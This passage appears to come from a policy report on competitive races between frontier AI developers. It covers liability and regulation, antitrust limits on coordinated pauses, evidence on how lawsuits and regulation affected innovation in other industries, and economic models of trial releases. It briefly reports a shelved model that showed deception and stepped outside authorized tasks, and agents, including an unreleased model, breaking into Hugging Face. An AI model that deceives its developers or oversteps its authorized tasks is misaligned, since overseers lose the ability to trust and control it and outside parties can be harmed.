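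Regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, because the teams would do better if all were careful but end up careless. Teams are careful without a rule when the risk is above 78%, and a rule that slows them down reduces their combined earnings when it is below 33%. In a long race, profits along the way matter more, and a team that starts careful and then copies its rival's last move can do well. Han and colleagues find that encouraging risk-taking can increase welfare even in a long race.

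However, they measure welfare by the average payoff of the racing teams. Their results also hold when rivals share the losses from a setback, but they leave out harm to people outside the race. A 1% risk of a $5 trillion disaster is far below 33%, so the model would favor speed even if nearly all the victims were outside the race. The model is a good reason not to regulate every competitive industry, but it is a poor guide to catastrophes.

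### Whether liability can correct a race

Suppose skipping a precaution would gain a developer $50 billion but raise the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, skipping the precaution would add $100 billion to its expected liability, so it would take the precaution whatever its rivals did, without any regulator or agreement. But if it could lose only $900 billion, skipping the precaution would add just $9 billion, so it would skip it. Liability would deter it only if it had at least $5 trillion to lose.

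Competition matters because it raises the developer's gain from skipping the precaution, which is $50 billion in this example. A developer with no close rival might save only the precaution's $3 billion cost, so $9 billion in expected damages would be enough to deter it. A negligence rule, under which a careful developer would owe nothing, helps only a little in a race. If the risk is 2% without the precaution, skipping it adds $18 billion to the developer's expected damages, still much less than the $50 billion gain.

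Liability can fail in a race even when the developer can pay in full. Much of what a developer gains by hurrying comes from its rival, so society doesn't gain it. In the two-developer game, suppose cutting safety also causes $3 billion of expected harm to strangers, and courts make the developer pay all of it. Against a careful rival, a developer earns $11 billion by cutting safety and $10 billion by being careful. Against a careless rival, it earns $3 billion by cutting safety and $2 billion by being careful. So both cut safety, and each earns $3 billion instead of the $10 billion it would earn if both were careful. To stop this, courts would have to make developers pay more than the harm they cause. A rule requiring both to be careful would work without either losing its place in the market.

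Fines have the same weakness as capped damages. In the $10 trillion example, a developer that skips the precaution still comes out $41 billion ahead after expected liability. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would take only $3 billion of that gain from a company with $100 billion in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day would cost it $365 million a year for one violation.

A power to block a release is stronger because it can take away the lead itself. Suppose an agency that discovers a skipped precaution makes the developer go back and take it, and the delay leaves the developer $30 billion worse off than if it had been careful from the start. If the agency misses the problem, the developer gains $41 billion by skipping the precaution. The developer will therefore be careful if the agency has more than about a 58% chance of finding the problem. An agency might have that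 good a chance of detecting that a developer skipped a particular test, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the developer had trained a model carefully enough.

### Signs of a race

Two leading developers have cited their rivals as a reason to relax their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

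Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge from its original policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

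These policies are better evidence than speeches because they change what a company has promised to do, but they don't show that either company released a more dangerous model as a result. OpenAI's clause could even discourage a rival from cutting safety, if the rival feared that OpenAI would do the same. It could also start the process Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others.

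In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, so the letter isn't wholly independent of the employers.

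Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wanted a slowdown to begin sooner, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he cited the break-in at Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceX also responded favorably.

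Anthropic was willing to admit evaluators on its own, but it wanted other companies to join it in limiting the pace of development. We would expect this in a collective action problem, since a company gives up little of its lead by admitting evaluators but could lose much of it by slowing down alone.

State lawmakers have also concluded that the race between developers is dangerous. The California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI do not limit how fast developers build, but in September 2026 their sponsors asked developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, said the framework would not replace government action, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

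### Other explanations

Competition doesn't always keep a developer from pausing. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes problems with deception and with staying within authorized tasks.

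OpenAI gave up a release while competing with other developers, and no law is known to have forced it to. However, it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the lost time may have been only weeks. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the break-in. The decision is good evidence that a developer will accept a short delay when its own tests reveal a problem, but weak evidence that one would accept a delay long enough to lose the lead.

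Competition can also reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" that works partly through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, soon become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that the mechanism works best for the company in the lead.

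Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but Anthropic's success gives it some support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as ahead of OpenAI, with two profitable quarters in a row, so a reputation for safety evidently hasn't prevented commercial success. But Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause, so that reputation did not remove the pressure from rivals. Customers also gain little from a pause meant to protect strangers.

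Critics suspect the leading companies exaggerate the danger to protect themselves from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* claims that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Karpf agrees that AI companies are racing to the bottom but doubts they should be allowed to police themselves.

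A company can have selfish motives and still be right about competition between developers, so the details of its proposal are a better guide to the proposal's merits. Rules that apply only to the largest developers, such as the requirement to admit evaluators, don't keep out startups. A limit on the pace of progress deserves more suspicion, because it could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect. An agency or legislature should therefore set such a limit, not the companies it would protect.

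### Agreements between rivals

US antitrust law might forbid developers from agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to stop developing and releasing models could fall into that category.

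Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer pause work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and fixed the problem. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but then no company can rely on the others to do so. A formal agreement carries a high risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failure would still hold back another's products. Commitments, verification and penalties for cheating help make a pause credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

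Safety might not be a defense if developers were sued under antitrust law for agreeing to a pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so if customers proved that a pause had cost them $10 billion, the developers would owe $30 billion. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government had promised not to.

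The state lawmakers' framework would face this antitrust problem because they want it to be jointly negotiated and verifiable, and their statement gives the companies no immunity. Amodei wants the US government to waive antitrust law for such coordination, but Constantin writes that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

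Developers can cooperate in less drastic ways. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that they can share accident reports, test each other's models and write common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint pilot evaluation in 2025. Fear of antitrust suits may discourage even this cooperation, so Felstead suggests clearer guidance and narrow legal protection.

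Felstead's cleanest solution to the antitrust problem of a pause is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. This gives regulation a clear advantage over voluntary agreements, and it would also answer critics who don't want the companies to settle the terms among themselves. Liability avoids the antitrust problem too, because each developer responds to the threat of damages on its own, but it can't coordinate a pause.

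### Developers abroad

Both instruments work best on companies that a country's courts and agencies can reach. Suppose A is American and B is foreign, and a US law adds $5 billion to A's expected cost of cutting safety but doesn't apply to B. If B cuts safety, A earns $2 billion by staying careful and $1 billion by cutting safety too. A therefore stays careful, but B earns $14 billion and takes most of the market with the less safe model. If the law applied to both, both would be careful and earn $10 billion each.

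Axios reports that US companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, where models that anyone can download are closing the gap. A Chinese developer that gives its model away may have no US customers and few US assets, so a victim who won in court might collect nothing. A regulator could bar American companies from offering the model, but could do little about copies that criminals had already downloaded. Rules based on where a company sells its model work better against developers that want to sell in a large market. They also reduce the benefit of moving abroad, because a company that moved would still have to follow them to sell in that market.

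The larger a country's lead, the more time its developers can spend on safety without losing it. If American developers are six months ahead, a two-month delay for testing still leaves them in front. Three such delays would use up the lead, unless the delays also slowed rivals or the developers could test one model while building the next.

Amodei wants to protect the lead over China by denying it advanced chips and the machines that make them. In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, a bigger lead makes the leading team safer, because its safety equals its lead divided by the hostility between teams. But if export controls also increased hostility, the safety gain could disappear. For example, if the lead doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 while hostility rose from 0.5 to 1, safety would stay at 0.4.

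Amodei still wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping the export controls. In his November essay, he welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but neither country could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.

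## What liability and regulation have cost innovation in other industries

A law that keeps a dangerous product off the market can also keep useful ones off it. Economists have measured this loss in several industries, usually by counting patents or new products before and after a legal change and comparing the trend with the trend for similar products that the change didn't cover. These counts are crude, because a patent on a life-saving heart valve counts the same as one on a slightly better bandage. But they make it possible to roughly compare how lawsuits and regulation affect innovation.

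### When liability encourages research

Liability makes risky products more expensive to sell but also makes safer ones more valuable. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s that paid different amounts for liability insurance. At the average cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, so a company that would have spent 4% of its sales on research spent 4.6%. At very high costs, liability lowered it. The study compares different companies instead of following a change in the law, so the results may reflect inventive companies paying more for insurance because they sell so many new products.

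Many US states have capped the damages that victims can collect for pain and suffering. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) tracked medical-instrument patents across states from 1985 to 2005 as these laws changed, and found about 14% fewer where a cap applied. Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make injuries less likely, and inventors respond to that demand. The drop was much larger in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery, than in fields where they sue less, such as dentistry.

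States choose whether to pass caps, so other differences between them may explain part of the drop. However, patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so these states probably weren't becoming less inventive in general. The study is also mainly about the liability of doctors who use the devices, not of the companies that make them. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a deployer, such as a hospital that had to pay for its chatbot's bad advice. That hospital would spend more on a model that made fewer mistakes, or on software that caught them.

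### When suppliers withdraw

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with such implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer and had far more money. Other suppliers of plastics and silicone became afraid to sell to any implant maker, and many stopped.

Suppose a supplier earns $200,000 a year from implant makers and has a 2% chance each year of lawsuits costing it $50 million. Its expected cost from lawsuits is $1 million a year, so it stops selling to them, even if patients would lose treatment worth far more than that.

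*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared implant patents with other medical device patents between 1985 and 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants that had caused the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Patients may also have wanted fewer implants after the scandals, but patents by American firms fell even relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. The suppliers' own polymer research didn't suffer, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of new devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries those devices might have caused.

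In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, though the researchers did not try to measure precisely how much of the recovery was due to the exemption.

Galasso and Luo suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where many small companies build on a few large suppliers. If a startup's medical chatbot injured patients and the startup went bankrupt, the victims would seek compensation from the developer of the underlying model. The developer might then refuse to serve medical startups. But DuPont sold a raw material and left its customers to test the implants, whereas an AI developer can often make the model safer. An exemption like the one from 1998 would make more sense for a company that only rents out computers.

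### What happens to companies in court

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Large groups of lawsuits over a type of device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. One possible reason is that lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product, because plaintiffs may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective.

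The effect was narrow and temporary. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, other types of device were unaffected, and the companies kept patenting at the same rate. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer.

A company with a faulty device might delay its next one even if nobody sued. To account for this, Galasso and Luo used the fact that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept some injury reports out of its public database, which affected how likely people were to sue. They still found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products. The study's main weakness is that its sample includes only leading companies, so it can't show how many startups a lawsuit would have destroyed.

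An AI developer could hardly leave a product unchanged for seven years while its rivals improved theirs. Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their chatbots within months of the first prominent lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The freeze seen in medical devices may therefore not happen with software that a company can update overnight.

### Small aircraft and old liabilities

Yearly sales of small planes in the United States fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blame the fall on liability expenses, which rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Although strict liability is meant to make products safer, they estimate that the accident rate was 25% to 35% higher between 1981 and 2000 because owners kept flying older planes. Higher prices also led some people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Recessions and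 a large stock of used planes could also have reduced sales, so liability probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

Small-plane manufacturers could face lawsuits over any plane they had ever made, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against the manufacturer once a small plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, report that Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small planes because of liability, soon started again. Piper also returned after a bankruptcy. This cutoff seems to have encouraged investment, although the strong economy of the late 1990s must also have helped.

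When a plane turned 18 and its owner lost the right to sue the manufacturer, the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok's summary of his published results with Helland. The manufacturer had designed the plane long before and could do little to change it, so any sudden change in safety had to come from owners and pilots. Owners flew these planes less often, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

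This result measures only how owners behave. It can't show whether manufacturers would design worse planes if nobody could sue them over new ones, so it isn't evidence that liability makes products more dangerous. Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful because they are on board, while someone whose AI agent might empty a stranger's bank account has much less to fear from an accident.

### Medical products that need approval

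The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. High-risk devices need evidence from clinical studies, at an average cost of $75 million. For moderate-risk devices, the maker usually has to show that the product is similar to one already on the market, which costs $24 million on average and delays sales by ten months. Low-risk devices mostly need only registration. These cost figures come from a survey of 204 companies, which had an interest in making the process look expensive.

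*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lower risk class with similar types that it did not move. Moving devices from the high-risk class to the moderate-risk class raised patent filings and applications to the FDA by 140% to 315%. Small companies with little experience of regulation accounted for the largest increases. Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

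When the FDA reclassified devices from moderate to low risk, such incidents fell. Rogers explains that FDA clearance had helped companies defend themselves in court, so with less regulation they had more to fear from lawsuits. Incidents fell mostly among larger firms, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily. Liability replaced regulation successfully in this case, but the products were simple and familiar, and their makers could pay damages.

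The percentages look less dramatic given the small numbers behind them. Fiedler points out in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, his slides on an earlier version of the study, that the move from high to moderate risk added 2.3 new devices a year to a base of only 0.5. He also describes the injury results as mixed and somewhat noisy. The FDA relaxed its rules only for established devices. Rogers calls review before sale a compelling approach for risky, groundbreaking products, and that description fits a frontier AI model better than it fits ventilator tubing.

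New drugs are a closer comparison. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that requiring companies to prove their drugs effective as well as safe had discouraged new drugs. The standard example on the other side is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale while the FDA withheld approval. If innovation is measured by counting new drugs, thalidomide's absence from American pharmacies counts as a loss. Approval can also help a good product sell. Galasso and Luo cite research finding that strict testing of coronary stents, which hold arteries open, encouraged doctors to adopt them by easing doubts about their quality.

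### Apps and the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies can do with personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. Developers can't easily predict which apps will become popular, so the number of new apps that would go on to succeed fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. The researchers estimate that, in the long run, users would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps beyond what they pay.

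The law covered any app with European users, so Janßen and colleagues struggled to find unaffected apps for comparison. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about 3% of its apps between the second and third quarters of 2018.

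This objection badly weakens the claim that the law drove out a third of apps. It weakens the finding about new apps less, although Google's stricter checks could have kept some of those out too. The law clearly had some effect. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

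Investors may also have pulled back. In NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), American investors' deals with EU startups fell from around 80 a month in 2014 to 50 after the law took effect, while their deals with US startups rose from 200 to about 350. But European investors made fewer deals in both places, so European regulation of startups can't be the only explanation.

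### What complying with AI laws costs

Most published figures on the cost of AI laws are forecasts. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats earlier estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. Eunews (2025) reports that simpler paperwork for smaller companies under the Act would save at least €225 million a year, but that figure accompanied the European Commission's own proposal to simplify the Act.

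California has published a more detailed forecast for new rules on automated decisions under its privacy law. The state expects them to cost businesses $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, a post on LessWrong. The post criticizes the state for averaging low, medium and high scenarios instead of giving a best estimate. AEI's version of the post, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calls such forecasts "notoriously unreliable". The rules also apply to ordinary businesses that use software to make decisions about people, so the total is weak evidence of what frontier developers would pay.

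Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what it costs to comply with California's SB 53. The cost is probably small for the largest companies, since the law mostly requires what they were already doing. Early comparisons of AI startups and medical AI products before and after the European Commission proposed the AI Act have given mixed results.

AI itself may reduce these costs. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. That would cut the cost of writing a safety report, but not the cost of waiting for an agency to read it.

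Regulation can also make a supplier withdraw, as liability did with implants. Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU and blamed regulatory uncertainty, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). A company that wants weaker rules has a reason to give that explanation, but European users went without the model either way.

### Which findings apply to AI developers

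The table shows each study's estimate of the effect of more liability or stricter regulation. If a study measured the effect of relaxing the law, the table shows the opposite change. For example, if lighter review raised patent filings by 140%, the table shows stricter review lowering them by 58%, measured from the higher level.

| Source of pressure | What the researchers counted | Estimated effect |
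|---|---|---|
| Average liability costs for manufacturers | Research spending relative to sales | +15% |
| No cap on damages for pain and suffering | Medical-instrument patents | +16% |
| Liability of material suppliers | Implant patents | −36% |
| Active lawsuits against a device maker | Chance of applying to sell a new device | −40% |
| High-risk instead of moderate-risk device review | Patent filings and FDA applications | −58% to −76% |
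| GDPR | Rate of new apps | −47% |

Ordinary liability seems to do research little harm, and may even help it, while sudden or very large liability can do a lot of damage. The reductions from regulation look larger, but the GDPR figure is doubtful and the device figure starts from a very small base. The number of products affected also matters. A rule that applies in advance affects every product it covers, including the safe ones. In the study of device companies, where each observation was one company in one product category for one year, only 0.4% of observations involved an active lawsuit. If those observations were otherwise typical, a 40% drop in their applications would have reduced total applications by less than 0.2%, though this leaves out products that companies never started because they feared a lawsuit.

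The leading AI developers most resemble the large device makers and DuPont. They can survive long lawsuits and pay for compliance, so the main risk is that they will stop serving small or risky customers. They are unlikely to abandon AI as DuPont abandoned implants, because AI is the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulation hurts them more through delay than through compliance costs.

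Startups are more exposed to both liability and regulation. They depend on suppliers that might withdraw, and the device study suggests that heavy review discourages inexperienced companies most. Exempting startups from frontier rules removes the direct cost of compliance, but it doesn't stop a developer from refusing to sell to them.

The aircraft law is the best guide to liability for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that publishes one may face claims for years over copies it can't update or recall, much as Cessna did over old planes. If it earns nothing from those copies, even modest expected liability costs could persuade it not to publish. A time limit on liability would help, but pilots who lost the right to sue still had reason to be careful because their own lives were at stake, which isn't true of a criminal using a downloaded model. None of these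 studies examines a product that its maker gives away and strangers can modify.

The evidence from implants, planes and apps also can't show how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a new model would bring society $12 billion of benefits a year, and two months of testing would cost $2 billion by postponing its release. The delay would be worthwhile if the tests led to changes that cut the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.04 percentage points. Evidence from those industries helps estimate the $2 billion, but not the reduction in risk.

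## Economic models and proposals that combine liability with regulation

Most hazardous industries face both lawsuits and regulation. An airline has to follow safety rules, and passengers can still sue it after a crash. Economists long treated the two mainly as alternatives, but since the 1980s several have explained why a society might want both. Recent models apply similar reasoning to AI, and some proposals would let a developer accept more regulation in exchange for fewer lawsuits.

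### A low minimum with liability on top

Suppose a large developer and a startup can each take no precautions, basic precautions costing $1 million, or full precautions costing $4 million. The chance of an accident is 3% with no precautions, 1% with basic ones and 0.5% with full ones. An accident at the large developer would cause $1 billion of harm, which it could pay. One at the startup would cause $300 million, but the startup has only $20 million. The table shows the precautions each takes, and their cost plus the expected harm that remains:

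| Policy | Large developer | Startup | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Full: $9 million | None: $9 million | $18 million |
| Basic precautions required, no liability | Basic: $11 million | Basic: $4 million | $15 million |
| Full precautions required, no liability | Full: $9 million | Full: $5.5 million | $14.5 million |
| Basic precautions required, with strict liability | Full: $9 million | Basic: $4 million | $13 million |

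Liability alone doesn't get the startup to take basic precautions, because they would save it only $400,000 in expected damages. A regulator that can't tell which developer is more dangerous has to apply the same rule to both, and without liability the stricter rule is slightly better. If developers are also liable, the regulator can relax the rule. The large developer will take full precautions anyway, and the startup avoids spending $3 million to prevent $1.5 million of harm.

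*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) showed that this can hold for a whole industry. Under liability alone, each firm minimizes its expected costs, x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where x is its spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, q the chance that victims sue, h the harm and y the firm's assets. If regulation also requires a minimum level of spending on care, the firm spends the greater of that minimum and the amount it would spend under liability alone.

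In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm, and every $7 spent on care roughly halves the chance of an accident. Without liability, the best regulatory standard is $86.12 of care. If every firm has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best policy is liability plus a $70 standard, which affects only the few firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If firms have $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time, the best standard is $76. If they have $60,000 and victims sue 50% of the time, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so it adds nothing and the best standard is again $86.12.

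A $5 trillion AI catastrophe resembles that last case, because even the largest developer could pay for only a fraction of the damage. State laws on frontier AI, which put their main duties on the largest developers, therefore make sense for catastrophes. But for an accident costing a few hundred million dollars, they put those duties on the wrong developers. Large developers already expect to pay for such an accident, while a startup may need a rule or compulsory insurance to make it careful.

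Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the risk that firms don't. Suppose firms that each have $80,000 believe that a common danger adds $10,000 to the harm from an accident. If they are right, the best standard is $70. If the danger really adds $20,000, the standard should be $81. If it adds nothing, the firms are already too careful and the regulator should set no standard. An AI agency could learn about such dangers by collecting incident reports from across the industry. It could also publish what it learned, which might make a higher standard unnecessary, but Shavell assumes the information is too technical for firms to use.

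### Uncertainty about what courts will require

Firms under a negligence rule face another problem, which is that they may not know what a court will consider careful. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that negligence alone works badly under uncertainty and that regulation can correct it. Like Shavell, they concluded that the safety standard should be lower than it would be without liability. (Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.)

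Suppose an accident would cost $500 million, and a developer can spend $6 million, $10 million or $12 million on testing. If courts are erratic, they would find the developer careful 50%, 60% or 65% of the time, depending on which amount it spent. If courts are more predictable, the figures are 0%, 50% and 100%. The developer's costs include its expected damages:

| Spending on tests | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, erratic courts | Developer's cost, more predictable courts |
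|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | $10 million | $16 million | $11 million | $16 million |
| $10 million | $5 million | $15 million | $12 million | $12.5 million |
| $12 million | $4 million | $16 million | $13.4 million | $12 million |

Suppose $10 million of testing would be best for society. With erratic courts, the developer spends $6 million, because more testing hardly improves its chances in court. With more predictable courts, it spends $12 million, because the last $2 million removes all risk of losing. A required minimum of $10 million would correct the underspending. A safe harbor, a rule that protects a developer from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions, would address the overspending. Here the condition would be spending $10 million on testing.

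Frontier developers are probably closer to the first case. No lawsuit so far has produced a verdict showing how much testing is enough, so a minimum would do more good now than a promise of protection.

Fatal accidents are another reason to combine liability with regulation. According to *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, negligence liability alone can be inefficient when damages only partly compensate the victim, as after a death, and when potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk.

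### Trial releases of AI

In Shavell's basic model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the developer and regulator of a new AI system may both lack this knowledge. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that first chooses how novel to make its system. A more novel system is more useful, but its effect on outsiders is harder to predict. The developer can then release the system to everyone immediately or try it on a small group first to learn how much harm it does.

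Immediate release is good for society if the system's value to users, u, is at least (N + 1)σ², where σ² is the expected harm to each person and N + 1 is the population plus the developer. Without regulation, the developer counts only the harm to itself and releases the system if u is at least σ². In a country of a million people, it would accept about a million times as much expected harm as society would.

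Unlimited liability would fully correct this, so Guerreiro and colleagues look at a developer whose liability can't exceed its revenue. Suppose a system is worth $100 million to its users, who pay that much for it. It has a 10% chance of doing $2 billion of harm to outsiders, and otherwise does none. The expected harm is $200 million, twice what the system is worth, so nobody should release it untested. But the developer can lose only its $100 million in revenue, so it expects to pay $10 million and releases the system.

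A mandatory trial solves the problem in this model. If the trial reveals the harm, the developer withdraws the system, because it would have to hand over all its revenue from a full release. If the trial reveals no harm, the developer releases the system without needing regulatory approval. The 2023 version therefore recommended mandatory testing plus liability, which comes close to the best possible outcome if trials are short. Regulatory approval without liability did worse, because developers would build systems that were too risky.

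The later versions, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), instead recommend that a regulator first decide whether the developer may release the system at once or must hold a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or order the system withdrawn. In these versions, this policy achieves the best possible outcome, while liability generally doesn't.

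Two changes to the model explain the new recommendation. The first is that developers can now be more optimistic than the rest of society, and a trial leaves some doubt about the harm. Suppose that after a trial society still sees a 10% chance of the $2 billion harm, but the developer sees only a 1% chance. A developer liable for all the harm would expect to pay $20 million, so it would release the system to earn $100 million. Liability now fails to prevent the release even if the developer can pay in full. In the 2023 version, a trial revealed the harm exactly, so the developer and society could not disagree about it afterward.

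A tax charged in advance has a related weakness, because it produces a trial of the right size only if it corrects for the developer's optimism. The regulator can't observe that optimism, and the developer can pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on the number of users works without this information because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and so will use its full allowance.

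The second change is that the developer starts with a finished system instead of choosing how novel to make it. This removes the reason approval fell short in 2023. In an intermediate version from September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues already favored testing and approval, but developers still chose the level of novelty, and the policy fell short of the best outcome.

The change in the recommendation is therefore not new evidence against liability. Real developers decide what to build and may also be too optimistic, and no version of the model shows a simple policy that fully solves both problems. A sensible response would be to let a regulator control release and keep developers liable afterwards, so that they have some reason not to build needlessly dangerous systems.

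The 2025 and 2026 versions also give a formula for the size of the trial:

Number of users = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

A trial with κ users would guarantee an informative result, so it never needs to be larger. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how the chance of learning something rises with the number of users. Λ is the expected later gain per person from acting on the results, divided by the expected net harm per trial user. Suppose N is 100 million, κ is 1 million and α is 0.5. If the later gain is $10 per person and the net harm is $1,000 per trial user, Λ is 0.01 and the best trial has 250,000 users. A developer that puts the net harm at $500 per user would want 1 million users.

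This calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. That may be right for political misinformation, but it poorly describes a model that helps one terrorist or escapes during a test. Even a small trial of such a model may be unsafe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included a model that had not yet been released to customers.

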